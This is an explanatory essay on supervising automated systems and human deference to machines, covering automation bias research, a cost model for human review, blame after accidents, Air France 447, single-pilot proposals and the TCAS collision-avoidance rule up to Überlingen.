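# When machines may act without supervision, and when people should follow their instructions

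## What acting without supervision means

An automated system acts without supervision when its actions take effect and no person approves or watches them one by one. Examples include a thermostat that switches on the heating overnight and software that approves or declines card payments. Newer systems built on artificial intelligence (AI) also act this way in work that people used to do themselves, such as answering letters or changing computer code. In a second situation, a person is present but has orders to do what the machine indicates. A warehouse worker, for example, walks to the next shelf shown on her handset. Nobody asks her whether the route makes sense, and her employer may object if she picks another.

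In both cases, no human judgment comes between the machine's output and its effect, even though one case involves no person and the other has a person doing all the physical work. *Deference* means following a machine's instructions without forming an independent judgment of the case. When a rule, a procedure or training demands this, the operator works under *required deference* and can hardly also serve as the check on the machine's mistakes.

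Makers, owners or regulators usually approve a machine to act alone only for certain tasks and conditions, called its *operating limits*. A robot mower, for example, might be approved to mow one fenced lawn in daylight and dry weather. Even within those limits, somebody has to decide how closely a person should watch the machine.

### Three kinds of supervision

Under *prior approval*, a person must agree before the machine's action takes effect. A banking app that fills in a transfer and waits for the customer to tap "confirm" works this way. Under *live supervision*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when the mower cuts the grass and its owner watches from the porch with the stop button in reach. Under *later review*, the machine acts unwatched and people check its record afterwards. For example, a spam filter moves messages to the junk folder all week,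 and on Friday the mailbox's owner looks through the folder for messages that don't belong there.

Prior approval can prevent a mistake. Live supervision can only stop one already under way, and only if the supervisor reacts quickly enough. Later review finds mistakes only after they have happened, so it suits reversible actions, such as filing a message, better than payments, which may be unrecoverable if they go to a scammer.

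The kind of supervision belongs to the action, and one system can have several. The mail program that files junk under later review may also draft a reply and hold it until the owner presses "send", which is prior approval, and then send a newsletter to 3,000 addresses while the owner watches the progress bar, ready to cancel. Asking whether that program is "supervised" gets no useful answer until one names the action. (The scales that grade cars and AI agents by their autonomy are coarser than this.)

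The popular phrase "human in the loop" blurs the distinction. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to several traditions. In aviation, the person in the loop had to prevent unintended harm, which is close to live supervision. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the person had to authorise consequential actions, which is prior approval. In machine learning, the person's responses were used to train the system further, which need not involve supervising its actions. The paper also describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests for permission stop paying close attention to what they approve. These users still formally give prior approval, but in practice they defer to the machine, even though no rule requires them to.

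### Why people miss a machine's errors

Besides fatigue, people supervising machines are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. *Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, distinguishes two forms. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

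Skitka's group had 80 students work through a simple flight simulation with 100 events that called for a response. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong directive on six others. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always right, but those with the aid still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

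The aided students still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students, because the aid helped them on the 88 events where it worked properly. In this experiment, the benefits of the machine outweighed the harm from automation bias.

Automation bias appears in some studies and not in others, and a laboratory figure is a poor guide to any particular workplace. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites an earlier meta-analysis in medicine, in which wrong advice from decision software made an incorrect clinical judgment 26% more likely. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI help and corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted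 nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine relied on paid online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that did not find it had experts doing work that matched their jobs. Some of the measured bias may therefore reflect people who had little reason to check.

The simplest remedy is to tell people about the bias, and European Union law makes some use of it. Under the AI Act's oversight rule, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and those people are meant to be aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that the Act concentrates on makers and neglects design and context as causes of the bias. Skitka's students partly support the objection, since they were warned and followed the aid anyway. Having people form their own judgment before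 they see the machine's advice looks more promising. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* supports this change with an experiment that used trainee teachers and written scenarios. The evidence is modest, but the change addresses deference directly.

A good machine creates a further difficulty, because its errors are rare and people are bad at finding rare things. In experiments where people search for a target among distractors, making the target rarer can by itself raise the share of missed targets from 10% to 30 or 40%, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people who seldom meet a target want much more evidence before reporting one, so they miss more targets and usually raise fewer false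 alarms too. The pooled data showed no reliable sign that people become worse at telling targets from distractors. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. Small studies reported the largest shifts, which suggests that publication bias has inflated the average.

Boredom seems to matter as well. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls, with a T on either 10% or 50% of the screens. After a quarter of the screens, they asked people whether their thoughts had been elsewhere. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when Ts were rare, though Dewis and colleagues do not claim that it explains them all. The task is very different from checking a plausible report, where a wrong figure does not look like an error, so people may well miss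 more errors there than the laboratory results suggest.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the general problem long before today's systems existed. Designers who automate a process but leave the operator to handle abnormal conditions may add to the problems with the human operator instead of removing them. The operator still has to deal with the hardest situations but gets less practice at them as the machine improves.

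### Who answers for an error

When a person fails to catch an error they were supposed to catch, calling them "responsible" can mean several things. *Responsibility for a task* means that the task is someone's job. *Accountability* is the duty of a person or organisation to explain an outcome and bear the consequences. *Liability* is the legal obligation to pay compensation or face punishment for harm. Suppose a dispensing machine in a pharmacy puts tablets of the wrong strength in a box. Checking the box was the assistant's job, the head pharmacist has to explain the mistake to the patient and the regulator, and the company that owns the pharmacy pays. The machine did most of the work, but it cannot answer for the mistake. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, thinks it reasonable to hold people to account for this reason, but notes that "human error" usually means the operator's error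 and seldom the designer's.

Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for the harm that a defective product causes, even if it was careful. Negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care. American courts often test for this with the Learned Hand formula, which Htin explains in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. A party is negligent if it didn't take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This formula is hard to apply to human checking of AI. If a hospital buys a system because it detects patterns that no doctor can see, a doctor's burden of verifying its output is close to infinite, and the formula gives no sensible answer. Htin proposes that courts look at what the makers and the organisations that deploy the system did to make checking possible. The European Union's Product Liability Directive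 makes it easier for victims to prove their case. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to show how an AI system caused the harm, the court presumes that it did, and the maker has to rebut that presumption.

Elish's subject is the blame that the public and the press assign, before or apart from any court judgment. A *moral crumple zone* is an operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator is harmed and the technology's reputation is protected.

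One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought the system had too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident primarily to human error. Elish grants that the operators made it worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident. There are more examples in aviation, where pilots have long been blamed for accidents.

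Operators are not always blamed. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the story broke nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and that the technicians could not have detected the malfunction unless patients reported pain. Operators are more likely to be blamed when the accident is sudden and public and when, in hindsight, they could have done something. An operator who is required to follow a machine's instructions and follows a wrong one seems especially likely to be blamed, since following it was both the job and the immediate cause of the harm.

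### When review is worth its cost

The Hand formula weighs a precaution against the harm it prevents, and a similar calculation can help decide whether to have a reviewer. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed using expected value to choose whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The calculation uses each one's rate of misses and false alarms, how serious each mistake is, and how often failures occur. A simpler version compares a machine that acts alone with one that needs approval before every action.

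Let *p* be the share of the machine's actions that are errors and *C* the cost of one error. Acting alone then costs, on average per case:

p × C

A reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors, wrongly overrules a share *f* of the correct actions, and adds a cost *D* in delay and labour. If wrongly overruling a correct action costs as much as an error, review costs:

p(1 − d)C + (1 − p)fC + D

In an invented example, p = 2%, C = 100, f = 1% and D = 0.5. Acting alone produces an average loss of 2.0 per case. A reviewer who catches half of the errors raises the loss to 2.48, made up of 1.0 from missed errors, 0.98 from correct actions wrongly overruled and 0.5 from the reviewer's time. The loss from wrongly overruled actions is so large because correct actions outnumber errors by 49 to 1. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors lowers the total to 1.68. The average loss is the same with or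 without a reviewer when the reviewer catches 74% of the errors (d = 74%).

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the machine improves until it errs in 1% of cases and nothing else changes, even a reviewer who caught every error would add more cost than she removed, and she would probably catch a smaller share of errors once they were that rare. However, the cautious searchers in Caruso and colleagues' data also raised fewer false alarms. If a reviewer raises none (f = 0), she brings the cost to 1.5 by catching only half of the errors, and is worth having. A reviewer who does raise false alarms is worth having if she catches about 30% of errors and blocking a correct action costs a tenth as much as an error, as it might when a held payment goes through an hour later.

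Real values for these quantities are scarce. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of people checking the work of AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Participants missed small but important errors. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, so it lowered D and left d about the same. The amount of review needed can also differ a good deal between similar machines. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

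The formula averages losses, so it doesn't distinguish a hundred small losses from one large loss that nobody can reverse. It also treats each case separately, although copies of the same software can make the same mistake everywhere on the same day. Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected, because reviewers' errors can also be correlated. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) notes that people who work with the same low rate of positives can err in the same direction, so pooling their answers does not cancel the misses.

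The owner of a new system often does not know p, its error rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tests before release often fail to predict how AI systems behave in use. In the illustration, if the true error rate is 5% rather than 2%, acting alone costs 5.0 and using the mediocre reviewer, who catches half of the errors, costs 3.95, so reviewing becomes the better choice. This is a fair argument for reviewing a new system closely until its record is long enough to estimate p.

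The formula also leaves out the value of having someone who answers for the decision. A person who has lost a benefit or received the wrong treatment may reasonably want an explanation from someone who can change the outcome, even if the machine makes mistakes less often than people do. A reviewer can give that explanation only if she had the time, information and authority to decide otherwise, and if she had none of these, her approval mainly determines who gets blamed.

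## Autopilots: the machine flies and the pilot answers for it

An autopilot keeps an aircraft at the altitude, heading or rate of climb that the pilots have set. It repeatedly compares each target with the measured value and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. On most airliners a second system, the autothrust, does the same for speed by adjusting the engines. The pilots select a *mode* for each kind of target. In altitude mode the aircraft stays level, in heading mode it turns to a compass direction and holds it, and in navigation mode it follows a route stored in the flight computer. The pilots still decide whether to fly around a storm, or where to land if a passenger falls ill.

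This is live supervision, and the pilots can switch the autopilot off. Designers of the older systems made sure that a failed autopilot could not prevent a pilot from doing so, as the law firm BLG notes in *Development of Automation in Aviation and Public Perception*. The autopilot also disconnects by itself, with a light and a loud alarm, when it cannot continue, for example because its sensors disagree. From that moment a pilot has to fly by hand. (Some other aircraft systems, such as the one behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, act without anyone selecting them.)

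### What regulators require

Airlines may let an autopilot fly passengers because several conditions are met together. The manufacturer must convince the regulator that dangerous failures are rare enough. The pilots must be qualified to fly that type of aircraft, take regular simulator checks, and follow approved procedures for normal flight and foreseeable faults. One of them must also be in command. In the United States, federal aviation regulations (14 CFR 91.3) make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation, and allow that pilot to break other flight rules as far as an emergency demands. The pilot in command keeps this full responsibility and authority while the autopilot is flying. International rules contain a similar principle.

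The best-known figure for the equipment is one in a billion. A failure that would cause a catastrophe, typically the loss of the aircraft, should happen no more than about once per billion flight hours. Regulators derived this target from accident records. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from failures of aircraft systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse than that tenth, and they assumed that an airliner has about 100 different failures that could be catastrophic. Sharing the allowance among them gives, per flight hour:

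(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ 10) ÷ 100 = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000

The target therefore applies to each type of failure separately, not to the aircraft as a whole, and it doesn't cover human error.

Nobody can confirm such a rate by testing, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Even 1,000 aircraft flying 4,000 hours a year each would need 250 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the reliability of the parts and the number of backups. If each of two channels fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, provided that the failures are independent. Failures of three identical sensors in the same icy cloud aren't independent, because the ice can block all three at once.

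Regulators allow milder failures to happen more often. On the usual scale, a failure classed as "major" may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, because regulators expect a trained crew to cope with it. If the crew's mistakes could turn such a failure into a crash, crews would have to cope 9,999 times out of 10,000 to keep those crashes down to one per billion hours. Regulators sort failures into classes by judging their likely effects, not by doing this multiplication, but their judgment still includes an estimate of how people will behave.

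### Air France 447

That estimate failed on 1 June 2009, when an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic and killed all 228 people aboard. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the flight from its recorders. The captain had gone to rest at about 2:02 a.m. (UTC), leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The one at the controls was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, and the one monitoring him was 37 and had 6,547. The aircraft was on autopilot at 35,000 feet, in slight turbulence. At about 2:08 the crew selected a heading 12 degrees to the left, probably to avoid weather on the radar, and then decided to slow down a little.

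Two minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed. The airspeed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot and then the autothrust disconnected. The flight-control computers also switched from "normal law" to "alternate law", which would not stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft. In a stall, the wings lose lift because their angle to the oncoming air (the *angle of attack*) is too steep, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose.

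| Time after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The copilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up; the stall warning sounds briefly soon afterwards |
| 11 seconds | The monitoring copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins; the copilot applies full thrust and keeps pulling up |
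| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The original fault made the left-hand speed display wrong for 29 seconds and the right-hand one for 61 seconds at most. If the crew had held roughly the same pitch and thrust, as the procedure for unreliable airspeed is meant to ensure, the aircraft would probably have kept flying. Instead it climbed to about 38,000 feet at up to 7,000 feet per minute, losing speed all the way, and in less than a minute it left the range of conditions in which it could fly.

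The BEA considers the flying copilot's first pull on the stick fairly easy to understand. The alarm came at night, in turbulence, after hours of calm, and the faulty readings made the aircraft appear to have dropped about 300 feet. The investigators found it harder to explain why he kept pulling. They suggest several possible reasons, including that the aircraft's rolling absorbed his attention and that he had wanted to climb before the trouble started. The monitoring copilot noticed the climb and told him several times to go down. The flying copilot pushed the nose down a little, but not enough to stop the climb.

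The pilots got poor help from the cockpit displays and alarms. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but the fault display did not show this. It listed consequences, such as the loss of autothrust, and showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that flying too fast was the main danger. A different alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning after it started.

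The stall warning later became misleading. The system treated the angle of attack as invalid whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so deep in the stall, with the angle above 40 degrees, the warning stopped. When the copilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice, he apparently responded by pulling up, which silenced it. To a pilot who didn't know how the system worked, lowering the nose, which was the correct action, would have seemed to cause the problem.

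He may also have been following a machine's instructions. The *flight director* is a pair of display bars that show a pilot flying by hand how to move the aircraft to meet the current target. The bars vanished when the speed readings failed, then reappeared several times. Shortly before the continuous stall warning, they came back in a mode that directed a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, and the crew never called out the change of mode. The investigators think it likely that the bars influenced the copilot, who may have believed they were guiding him back to his cruising level. Under the procedure for unreliable airspeed, crews should switch the flight director off for this reason, but neither pilot called for the procedure. If the investigators are right, the copilot deferred to one automated instruction while another part of the system was warning him of a stall. He was not required to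 follow the bars, but they were among the few indications that seemed to make sense.

The BEA concluded that the surprise was normal and any crew would have felt it in the first seconds. The rest of its explanation concerns training. Neither copilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude or using the unreliable-airspeed procedure there. Both had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the previous six months, but it produced no fault messages, while the real failure produced many. In earlier incidents of the same kind, almost all crews who heard a stall warning had also thought it irrelevant, and crews had not used the emergency manoeuvre for lost airspeed. Those aircraft had stayed close to their flight paths, so nobody treated the crews' responses as dangerous.

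Ordinary work also gave them little practice. In the previous six months, the copilot at the controls had logged 368 hours, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. The autopilot flies the plane during cruise, which makes up most of a long-haul flight. Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes* describes how pilots who mainly supervise can lose basic flying skills, a problem Bainbridge had predicted for operators in general.

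The airline, the manufacturer and the authorities had known about the icing and discussed it at length. Airbus and Air France had begun to replace the probes, and Air France modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. The European regulator had decided not to make the replacement mandatory. All of them considered the risk under control because a procedure for lost airspeed existed. But certification assumes an ordinary crew with suitable training, and the BEA found no defined method for checking whether a training programme is suitable. It also found that the assumptions about crew behaviour behind the "major" classification had not held in this accident.

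The human backup failed much as the three probes in one cloud had, because its safeguards were not independent. Under the safety model, pilots would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. But losing control of the flight path made the fault harder to diagnose, and without a diagnosis the pilots could not regain control.

### Who took the blame

The BEA investigates to improve safety and leaves blame to others. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) examined how others have assigned it, from the early autopilots and the beginnings of aviation regulation to litigation, regulation and accident investigation in the automated cockpit. They found that attention stayed on human responsibility even as machines took over more of what humans had done. In a later essay, excerpted by afairless (2021) in *What I Read*, Elish wrote that ideas of liability had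 not kept up with the technology, and that as control moved to automated systems, the nearest human operators took the blame for the shortcomings of equipment reputed to be foolproof.

Elish and Hwang did not expect driverless cars to cause a legal crisis, but they wanted the debate about liability to take more account of designers and engineers, who know far more about a system than its buyers do. Their history identifies a pattern but does not measure it, so we cannot tell from it what share of the blamed pilots had made mistakes that a better pilot would have avoided. A rule that names the pilot as responsible will also bring pilots into most disputes, whatever caused the accident.

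Elish later used Flight 447 as an example of a moral crumple zone. MIT Technology Review's summary of her argument contrasts the official findings, which pointed to both design and training, with press coverage that held the autopilot blameless. A French trial court acquitted Air France and Airbus in 2023, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved these caused the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. The presiding judge said that the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted.

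The prosecutors had focused on poor training and on the companies' failure to follow up earlier incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026). The court fined each company the maximum of €225,000, a few minutes of its revenue. Both said they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026), so the case was still unresolved after seventeen years. The verdict is a clear exception to Elish and Hwang's pattern. It also goes further than the investigators' findings, which include the copilot's handling of the aircraft among the events that led to the crash.

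An aircraft in trouble needs one person who can decide at once, overrule the machine and break a rule if necessary. This is a good reply to the complaint that the pilot bears too much responsibility. Commercial flying has become very safe under this arrangement, but that doesn't prove the point, because engines, navigation, weather radar and training improved over the same decades. Flight 447 offers the argument some support, because authority in that cockpit was unclear.

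The captain had left the cockpit without explicitly naming a deputy. The BEA questioned why he had implicitly given the role to the less experienced of the two copilots. About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the monitoring copilot said he was taking the controls, and his colleague took them back almost immediately without a word. Later both moved their sidesticks at the same time. On this aircraft neither pilot can easily see what the other is doing with his stick. A clearer chain of command might have helped, although the captain had undisputed authority once he returned and could not work out what was happening either.

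The case for final authority is mainly about who decides during the flight, while Elish and Hwang's complaint is mainly about who is held responsible afterwards. A legal system can give the pilot final authority in flight and still hold the manufacturer responsible for the displays and the airline for the training. Final authority is a weak reason to blame a pilot whose instruments didn't show the information needed to use it.

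### One pilot awake in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps. According to EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, European rules currently require two pilots at the controls of every jet airliner, and of any other airliner with more than nine passenger seats. The rules allow short breaks, such as a visit to the toilet. To change the rule, the industry would have to show that one pilot in cruise is at least as safe as two.

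EASA commissioned a study of the question from outside researchers. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines the study's results from interviews, a large survey, earlier research and simulator experiments. One set of experiments, at a training centre in Munich in September 2024, tested how pilots in an Airbus A350 simulator managed normal flight and failures. The proposed arrangement had one pilot away from the cockpit for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and hear a briefing. Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate the same level of safety as with two pilots.

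A lone pilot may fall ill or fall asleep. Earlier simulator work suggested that a second pilot takes an average of 90 seconds to notice that the other is incapacitated. Cameras, eye trackers and heart-rate sensors cannot yet detect incapacitation as accurately, especially when it is only partial. A second pilot can notice sweating or an odd remark and ask a question. Software that checks for illogical commands would be slow to detect a problem in cruise, because even a healthy pilot may give no commands for a long time.

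The sleeping pilot is also a slow backup. People can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, a state called *sleep inertia*, and tend to misjudge how well they have recovered. The experiments imposed a 15-minute recovery period, longer than the whole descent of Flight 447, in which the woken pilot was not to act or take part in decisions. Most participants found this hard to obey, and several called a fixed period unrealistic.

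A lone pilot has nobody to check her decisions. In one simulated flight, the pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake went uncorrected until the resting pilot returned and the two reviewed the decision together. Software could check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no substitute for all the checks a second pilot makes. A pilot flying alone would also have to stay strapped in for the entire segment, but healthy pilots go only a little over two hours between toilet visits on average.

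The study shows that the case for one pilot has not yet succeeded, but not that it never could. The researchers could not judge how well some planned systems would work, because the manufacturers had not given them details. The simulator experiment on sleep inertia found no effect on crews' performance when they had to cut the rest period short, although few pilots took part. A second pilot also does not guarantee safety, since Flight 447 had two in the cockpit throughout. Still, it seems right that the burden of proof falls on those who want the change, because it would remove a safeguard.

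The expected gain was modest too. The researchers found that most of an airline's costs would stay the same unless regulators also let crews work longer shifts, and they saw no sign of such a change. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reported that the regulator had concluded it needs more research and new technology before it can recommend the idea. EASA now plans to develop a "smart cockpit" that monitors the pilots' alertness and reduces their workload, and to try it first with two pilots aboard, so the second pilot will still be awake if the equipment fails.

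### What the comparison with autopilots depends on

People who want to let a new machine work under light supervision often compare it to an autopilot, since in both cases the machine does the routine work and a person remains responsible. Supervised autopilots depend on a narrow function, a trained supervisor, time to recover, failures that are easy to notice, and independent investigation of accidents, so the comparison is weaker for a machine that lacks any of these.

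An autopilot is easy to check because its function is narrow. It holds a few quantities at chosen values, so a pilot can tell whether it is holding altitude by comparing two numbers. Engineers can also list the ways it might fail and estimate how often each will happen. The one-in-a-billion target would mean little without this analysis. By contrast, properly checking a legal contract drafted by a machine can take almost as much skill and time as writing one, and nobody can list all the ways it could be wrong.

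A pilot supervising an autopilot can fly the plane herself, so she can recognise when the autopilot is flying badly and take over. Flight 447 showed that she must also be able to fly in the conditions in which the autopilot disconnects, since those are often the ones it could not manage. The BEA recommended regular compulsory exercises in recovering from stalls and near-stalls by hand, including at high altitude.

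A pilot's time to recover comes largely from height. In cruise, the aircraft is several miles above the ground and usually far from other traffic, so a pilot can be confused for a few seconds and still recover. But the time available for recovery is much shorter than the time until impact. The copilots on Flight 447 had more than four minutes before they hit the sea, but less than a minute before the aircraft left the conditions in which it could fly. A driver supervising Tesla's Autopilot, which steers a car and controls its speed, may have a second or two.

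An autopilot that sounds an alarm when it disconnects spares the pilot from searching for rare errors, which people do badly. But an alarm is not enough by itself. The crew of Flight 447 learned immediately that the autopilot had stopped, but the display never showed why. A system whose wrong answers look exactly like its right ones gives no alarm, so its supervisor has to check every answer and will probably stop doing so.

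Independent investigation allows the other safeguards to improve. The European pilots' association ECA, which has an interest in keeping two pilots in the cockpit, attributes aviation's safety to learning from mistakes, and the history of Flight 447 supports that view. Searchers took nearly two years to find the wreck, 3,900 metres down, and bring up the recorders. The investigators then set up a separate group, including pilots, a doctor and a specialist in cognitive science, to work out why the crew had behaved as they did. The inquiry led to 41 safety recommendations, on subjects from pilot training to cockpit displays.

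But it came late. Crews had reported many of the earlier airspeed failures too vaguely for anyone to analyse them well, and investigators often had neither a cockpit recording nor prompt testimony. Better records of those harmless incidents might have shown that pilots were not using the procedure everyone relied on. An organisation that doesn't record its machine's near misses, or lets only the manufacturer see the records, probably won't discover a similar problem until there is an accident.

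## Collision warnings that pilots must obey

Pilots supervise the autopilot, but they must obey the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II). It detects aircraft that may be about to collide and tells their pilots to climb, descend or level off. Pilots must comply at once, even if an air traffic controller has just told them to do the opposite. Aviation settled on this rule only after a near-collision and a collision. In both, one crew followed the system's instruction and the other did not.

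### From transponder reply to order

Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that answers an incoming signal by sending back the aircraft's identity and altitude. TCAS II interrogates the transponders around it every second, out to about 14 nautical miles, and tracks each aircraft's distance and height. It then estimates how soon the two aircraft will be closest:

time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed

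Two jets flying head-on, each at 480 knots, close at 960 knots, so when they are 8 nautical miles apart they are 30 seconds from meeting. A system that relied on distance alone would warn too late about these jets, or too early about a slow aircraft ahead. TCAS II also checks height, and alerts only if the vertical gap is small or soon will be.

According to ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter from the United Nations aviation agency to its member states, the first alert, a *traffic advisory*, comes 15 to 48 seconds before closest approach. It helps the pilots look for the other aircraft but does not require a maneuver. If the danger remains, a *resolution advisory*, which is an order despite its name, follows 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach. For example, a voice calls "Climb, climb", and a green band on an instrument marks the required vertical speed,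 usually 1,500 feet per minute. The pilots have five seconds to start responding. TCAS II never orders a turn, because it does not measure the other aircraft's direction precisely enough.

If both aircraft have TCAS II, the units coordinate by radio so that when one instructs its crew to climb, the other instructs its crew to descend. Each unit reassesses the situation every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse its instruction.

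A controller on the ground usually has poorer information than TCAS II about the last few hundred feet between two aircraft. Law (2002) pointed out in *ACAS Bulletin*, a safety notice from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, that controllers' radar updated only every 4 to 10 seconds and gave altitude in steps of 100 feet. If an aircraft suddenly climbed or descended, the altitude on the controller's screen could be wrong by up to 500 feet. The controller also has to notice the conflict, think of a solution and communicate it over a busy radio channel, whereas TCAS II picks a manoeuvre in less than a second.

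### Why one crew's disobedience endangers both

Coordination works only if both crews obey TCAS II. In one of Law's cases, a controller mistakenly cleared an Airbus A319 to climb towards an A340. TCAS II told the A319 to climb and the A340 to descend. Both crews obeyed, although the A319's pilot had already begun to descend on the controller's instruction and the A340 had clearance to climb. The aircraft passed 1,020 feet apart vertically.

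In another case, a small BAe 146 jet and a Boeing 747 were both climbing after take-off. The 747's crew received an order to descend and followed it. The BAe 146's pilot had an order to climb, but he could see that the 747's nose was still pointing up, and the controller had told him that it was above him and climbing. So he decided to go underneath it. Both aircraft descended, and they passed 100 feet apart vertically and half a nautical mile apart horizontally.

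The two pilots' actions were dangerous in combination, though either might have been safe alone. ICAO's training guidance concludes that a crew that ignores a TCAS II order loses its own protection and also limits what the other aircraft's unit can do. This leaves the other crew worse protected than if the first crew's aircraft had carried no TCAS II.

### Japan in 2001 and Überlingen in 2002

On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 climbing out of Tokyo and a DC-10 of the same airline were converging at about 37,000 feet. A trainee controller meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but used the 747's flight number. The 747's captain began to descend, and then TCAS II ordered him to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The DC-10's crew obeyed, but the 747's captain kept descending. At the last moment the DC-10's pilot stopped descending, and the 747 dived beneath it so violently that about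 100 people were hurt.

Law describes what appears to be the same event, without naming the airline. In his account, the 747's pilot could see the DC-10 and chose to avoid it by eye, and the airline's procedures at the time gave such manoeuvres precedence over TCAS II. If so, the captain was following his airline's procedures when he disobeyed the system.

Japan's investigators published their report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after 71 people died in a collision in which a controller's instruction had conflicted with an advisory. They recommended that ICAO strengthen its warnings against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, and stress the importance of following an advisory even when a controller instructs otherwise.

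On the night of 1 July, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev carrying a party of schoolchildren to Barcelona and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss company Skyguide controlled this airspace from Zurich, where one controller was working two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual warning of converging aircraft on his screen, along with the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him by phone.

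According to the investigation report by Germany's accident bureau, the BFU, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend about 43 seconds before the impact. Seven seconds later, TCAS II ordered the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend, and the 757's pilots obeyed. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the system was ordering a climb, and another pilot replied that the controller was sending them down. The controller, unaware of either order, repeated his instruction. The 757's crew reported their TCAS descent about 13 seconds before the impact, but the controller was busy with another aircraft and did not react. Both aircraft were still descending when they collided.

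The Tupolev's crew had some grounds for their choice. Their operating manual treated controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional one. ICAO's texts were not much clearer. Its 1997 training guidance advised pilots who received conflicting instructions to follow TCAS, but its rules of the air left the pilot in command responsible for taking whatever action would "best avert a collision".

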